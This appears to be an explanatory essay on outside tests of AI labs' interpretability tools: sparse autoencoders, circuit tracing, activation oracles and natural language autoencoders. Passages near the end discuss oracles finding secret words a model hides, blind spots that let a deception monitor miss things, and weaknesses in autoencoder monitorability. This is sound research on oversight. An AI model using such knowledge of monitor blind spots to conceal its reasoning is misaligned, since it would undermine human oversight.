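Google DeepMind kept releasing SAEs. On December 19, 2025, it published Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders. While an SAE reconstructs an activation, a transcoder uses a few latents to predict the output of the MLP, one part of a layer, for a given input.

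In the technical paper, Google DeepMind reports how accurately the SAEs reconstruct activations, how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace the original activations, how often latents fire, and how well a language model can explain them. The paper gives no scores from RAVEL, SAEBench, AxBench or MIB, and cites none of them. It repeats the lab's 2024 statement that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, which is as much a reason to doubt the measures the lab reported as to doubt any single benchmark.

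The paper's open problems include whether anyone can find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, and how the SAEs would perform on them. Outsiders and the lab's own team had already made such comparisons for the first Gemma Scope. The question was still open for the new SAEs, but the lab could have answered part of it before the release by running existing tests.

Outside research affected how the lab trained the SAEs. The lab adopted Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption, a fault that outsiders had named and measured. It is less clear whether SAEBench's rankings had any effect, because Nanda had helped write a paper on the Matryoshka design and would have known about its advantages anyway. The lab also fine-tuned some of the SAEs with a method that Karvonen had published independently.

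On its web page for the release, Google DeepMind says that Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. The technical paper has no absorption scores and no comparison of SAEs trained with and without it, so readers cannot check from the paper how much it helped. The appendix shows only that latents in the smaller nested subsets tend to fire more often, as expected from the design.

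One of the lab's internal findings had a more visible effect. Smith and colleagues noticed that some latents fire constantly but mean little, which an average interpretability score can hide. They tried penalizing frequently firing latents during training, and Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of this penalty. According to the technical paper, an aggressive form of it eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time.

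Outside researchers have started to test the new release, Gemma Scope 2. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the release's transcoders and the probing datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The conclusion, given in the subtitle, is that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

### Anthropic's tests of other groups' designs

In June 2024, Anthropic tested claims that Google DeepMind's Gated SAE and OpenAI's TopK SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE at the same sparsity. It found a significant benefit from both.

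This didn't show that the latents were any easier to understand, so Anthropic built two more tests, described in its August 2024 *Circuits Updates*. The first uses two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involves a certain concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. A judge, Claude 3 Haiku, is given texts on which a latent fires strongly and has to predict which of the two sentences activates it. In the second, the judge is given texts for two different latents and has to decide which latent fires on a further text.

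The newer designs beat the standard SAE, but the tests could not distinguish between them. Anthropic concluded that its tests were probably not sensitive enough to do so, and warned against reading much into small differences. SAEBench found the same pattern the following year with a wider range of metrics.

Anthropic kept the metrics that tracked the SAE's training loss, because it strongly expected a lower loss to mean better latents. The weakness of this approach is that a metric selected for agreeing with the loss may well miss the same faults as the loss. SAEBench and SynthSAEBench later showed that the SAE with the best reconstruction can be a poor choice on other measures.

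In the comparison, Anthropic combined the main change from each paper with its own settings instead of copying each group's full recipe, so the inventors of a design could have objected that Anthropic had not tested it properly. Outsiders face the same problem when they test a lab's method.

Anthropic wrote in the same update that the field needed a suite of diverse evaluations. The trial version of SAEBench appeared four months later, and Marks was one of its designers. Neither group says that the update led to SAEBench, and Karvonen and colleagues had been working on SAE evaluation before the update.

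Anthropic continued its SAE research after Google DeepMind changed its priorities. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new SAE design, from its Fellows programme, that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Outsiders repeat circuit tracing

Anthropic's best-known interpretability work of 2025 used attribution graphs, which trace how latents affect one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, and reported mechanisms for behaviours such as multi-step reasoning and planning rhymes.

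That May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme led the project, with help from Decode Research. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) reports that Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly. This deals with one of the main difficulties in outside testing, because a lab can hardly dismiss a copy of its method as a bad one if it helped to build it.

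In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint account of the replications. They report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Gemma-2-2B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Texas became active first, followed by latents that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

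Interventions supported this account. Lin reports that suppressing the Texas latents made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and that turning on a latent for California made it answer "Sacramento".

The replications also exposed faults, which Anthropic's researchers helped write up. Other work suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix-like shape and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show something like a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can break up such geometric structures. They also say that many graphs contain too much activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce, which hides the important steps.

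The lab's response is well documented. Its researchers co-authored a list of limitations based partly on work by other organisations. Because the method's inventors collaborated on the list, it is weaker evidence than a replication by people with no stake in the outcome.

Goodfire's part of the work came closer to an independent test because the company wrote its own code and chose a task that other researchers had already partly explained. In the task, described in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Previous research had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

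Goodfire found latents that clearly related to the task, but some of the most influential ones behaved differently from those neurons. One promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it could favour 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Goodfire's transcoder performed about as well as Anthropic had reported for its own, so poor replication probably doesn't explain the difference.

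Goodfire treats the result as a validation of the method with some intriguing differences. That seems slightly generous, because a reader who had seen only these latents might have described the mechanism wrongly. Still, the method found relevant parts of the computation without guidance on where to look. Goodfire also chose the latents from a graph of a single prompt, and a study of many prompts might have come closer to the known circuit.

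### Rhymes and introspection

Two of Anthropic's findings have led other researchers to look for similar effects in open models. The first is that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Before it starts the second line of a couplet, the model represents a possible last word, and changing that representation changes how the line ends. Anthropic found that the effect was concentrated at one position in the text, before the line began.

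*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic had checked this result from start to finish, because the model and its 30-million-latent transcoder were both closed. The study ran the same intervention on seven pairings of an open model with an open transcoder, using models it describes as two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Haiku. The size of the effect differed by up to six orders of magnitude between transcoders, and the paper attributes this to the transcoder rather than the model. If so, the size of the effect in one of these experiments is poor evidence of how strongly the model plans.

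In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen also looked for rhyme planning in Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They reproduced the finding and argue that this kind of planning emerges as models get larger. If they are right, failing to find it in a small model would be only weak evidence that Haiku doesn't plan rhymes. Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna took part in its Fellows programme, so the study extends the lab's claim to open models but is not an outside check.

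In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic reports adding the direction that represents a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. The paper concludes that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, and that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes two outside replications. Vogel reproduced the detection result in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but found that how often the model said yes depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. Lederman and Mahowald also reproduced it in open models. They then investigated a less interesting explanation, that the model reports an anomaly because the added direction makes it treat the preceding text as unlikely.

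These replications support the claim that the experiment works on models other than Claude. They also give Anthropic's critics something specific to test, which is whether the same explanation applies to Claude. They are not evidence that Anthropic has changed its claim in response.

### OpenAI and Alibaba

There is less evidence about other labs. OpenAI's main SAE paper came out before SAEBench, AxBench and MIB, so it could not have included their scores. OpenAI's interpretability research has since also moved towards training models with mostly zero weights, which makes their circuits easier to read. This shift came after the negative results on SAEs, but that does not mean they caused it.

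The Neuronpedia website lists that OpenAI work, Alibaba's Qwen Scope and SAEBench. A lab's work can appear there without the lab having run the benchmark, and it is unclear whether Alibaba has scored Qwen Scope on any outside test. Outsiders have also trained SAEs on the labs' models. The site lists some that Karvonen and Chanin trained on Qwen models and some that Andy Arditi trained on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

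### Tools that turn activations into text

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have been building tools that translate activations into text. Benchmarks for SAEs cannot score these tools directly, because they produce sentences rather than a dictionary of latents.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a simple test of an outside method for making a model explain its own latents. The researchers inserted a latent's direction in place of X in the phrase "The meaning of the word X is" and let the model finish the sentence. This worked in a small model for simple concepts such as "big", but on Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for spreadsheets produced a definition of a sheet of paper or metal. Anthropic found that the method succeeded less often on larger models, so a method that works on a small open model may not work on a large closed one.

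*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Marks and others, 2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training includes questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

An oracle can give a correct answer without revealing anything about the model's thinking. It may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone who read the text could. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

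In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) introduced AObench, a benchmark of 11 tasks, to try to limit the problem. In one task, the oracle receives activations from the same words preceded by different contexts, and passes only if its answers change meaningfully. In others, it has to find a secret word that the model avoids saying, or predict whether the model is about to change its mind.

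The researchers ran AObench on oracles for Qwen3-8B, an open model. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the original kind of oracle scored 0.244 and their improved version scored 0.435. They found that the improved version still often made things up. Oracles trained specifically for narrow tasks matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. In an early run, a version that read the text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though the researchers do not consider that result strong evidence.

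Small choices in the design of a test can hide an oracle's abilities. When asked whether a response was sycophantic, the original oracle tended to answer "no" regardless of the evidence, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But it generally gave "yes" a higher score when the response was sycophantic, resulting in an AUROC of 0.83. The near-chance performance reported earlier on such tasks was therefore largely a result of the scoring method.

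AObench is independent of Anthropic in the sense that most of its authors don't work there, but Nanda and Karvonen mentored the project. The team that built the benchmark also built the best-scoring oracle, as happened with several SAE benchmarks.

Other outside tests have examined whether a reader can tell when to trust an oracle. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether four oracles could recover a secret word from Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. When an oracle had to answer in its own words, the best guide to its reliability was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. Bauer and colleagues found something similar on their secret-word task. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the items reached that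 level of agreement.

When an oracle does not report a concept, the result is harder to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts and stresses that a concept can be present in the activations even if the oracle cannot describe it. A monitor that reports no sign of deception may have such a blind spot.

### An outside test of natural language autoencoders

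Anthropic introduced its own tool in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One model writes an English explanation of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector ĥ points in nearly the same direction as the original h:

loss = 1 − cos(h, ĥ)

Kantamneni, who led the critical study of SAE probes, also co-wrote the paper on Anthropic's new tool. Researchers evidently carry experience between outside tests and lab projects, but this overlap doesn't show that the earlier study led Anthropic to develop the tool.

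Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that this loss doesn't require an explanation to rule anything out. If a user wants a recipe for lentil soup, the correct explanation might produce a vector with a cosine of 0.90, while one taken from a conversation about tax law might produce 0.40. But an explanation that mentions tomato soup could also score about 0.90, so training would do little to discourage the mistake.

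Denamganaï tested one released autoencoder on 40 conversations. The autoencoder's second model rebuilt a vector from each candidate explanation, and the explanation was scored by how closely that vector matched the real activation. The right explanation scored higher than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a version of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance and could be luck.

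The rebuilt vectors barely changed when a third model reworded the explanations but kept their meaning, so the original two models had not simply developed a private code.

The experiment has only 35 cases of this harder kind, and it assumes that the original explanation was true. If the autoencoder had got some details wrong, the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the edited version. Either way, a reader would have little reason to trust individual details in these explanations. Denamganaï also tested only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Claims about what a model plans or intends, which matter most for monitoring, remain untested.

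Denamganaï recommends training the autoencoder to distinguish true explanations from close rivals, and evaluating it the same way.
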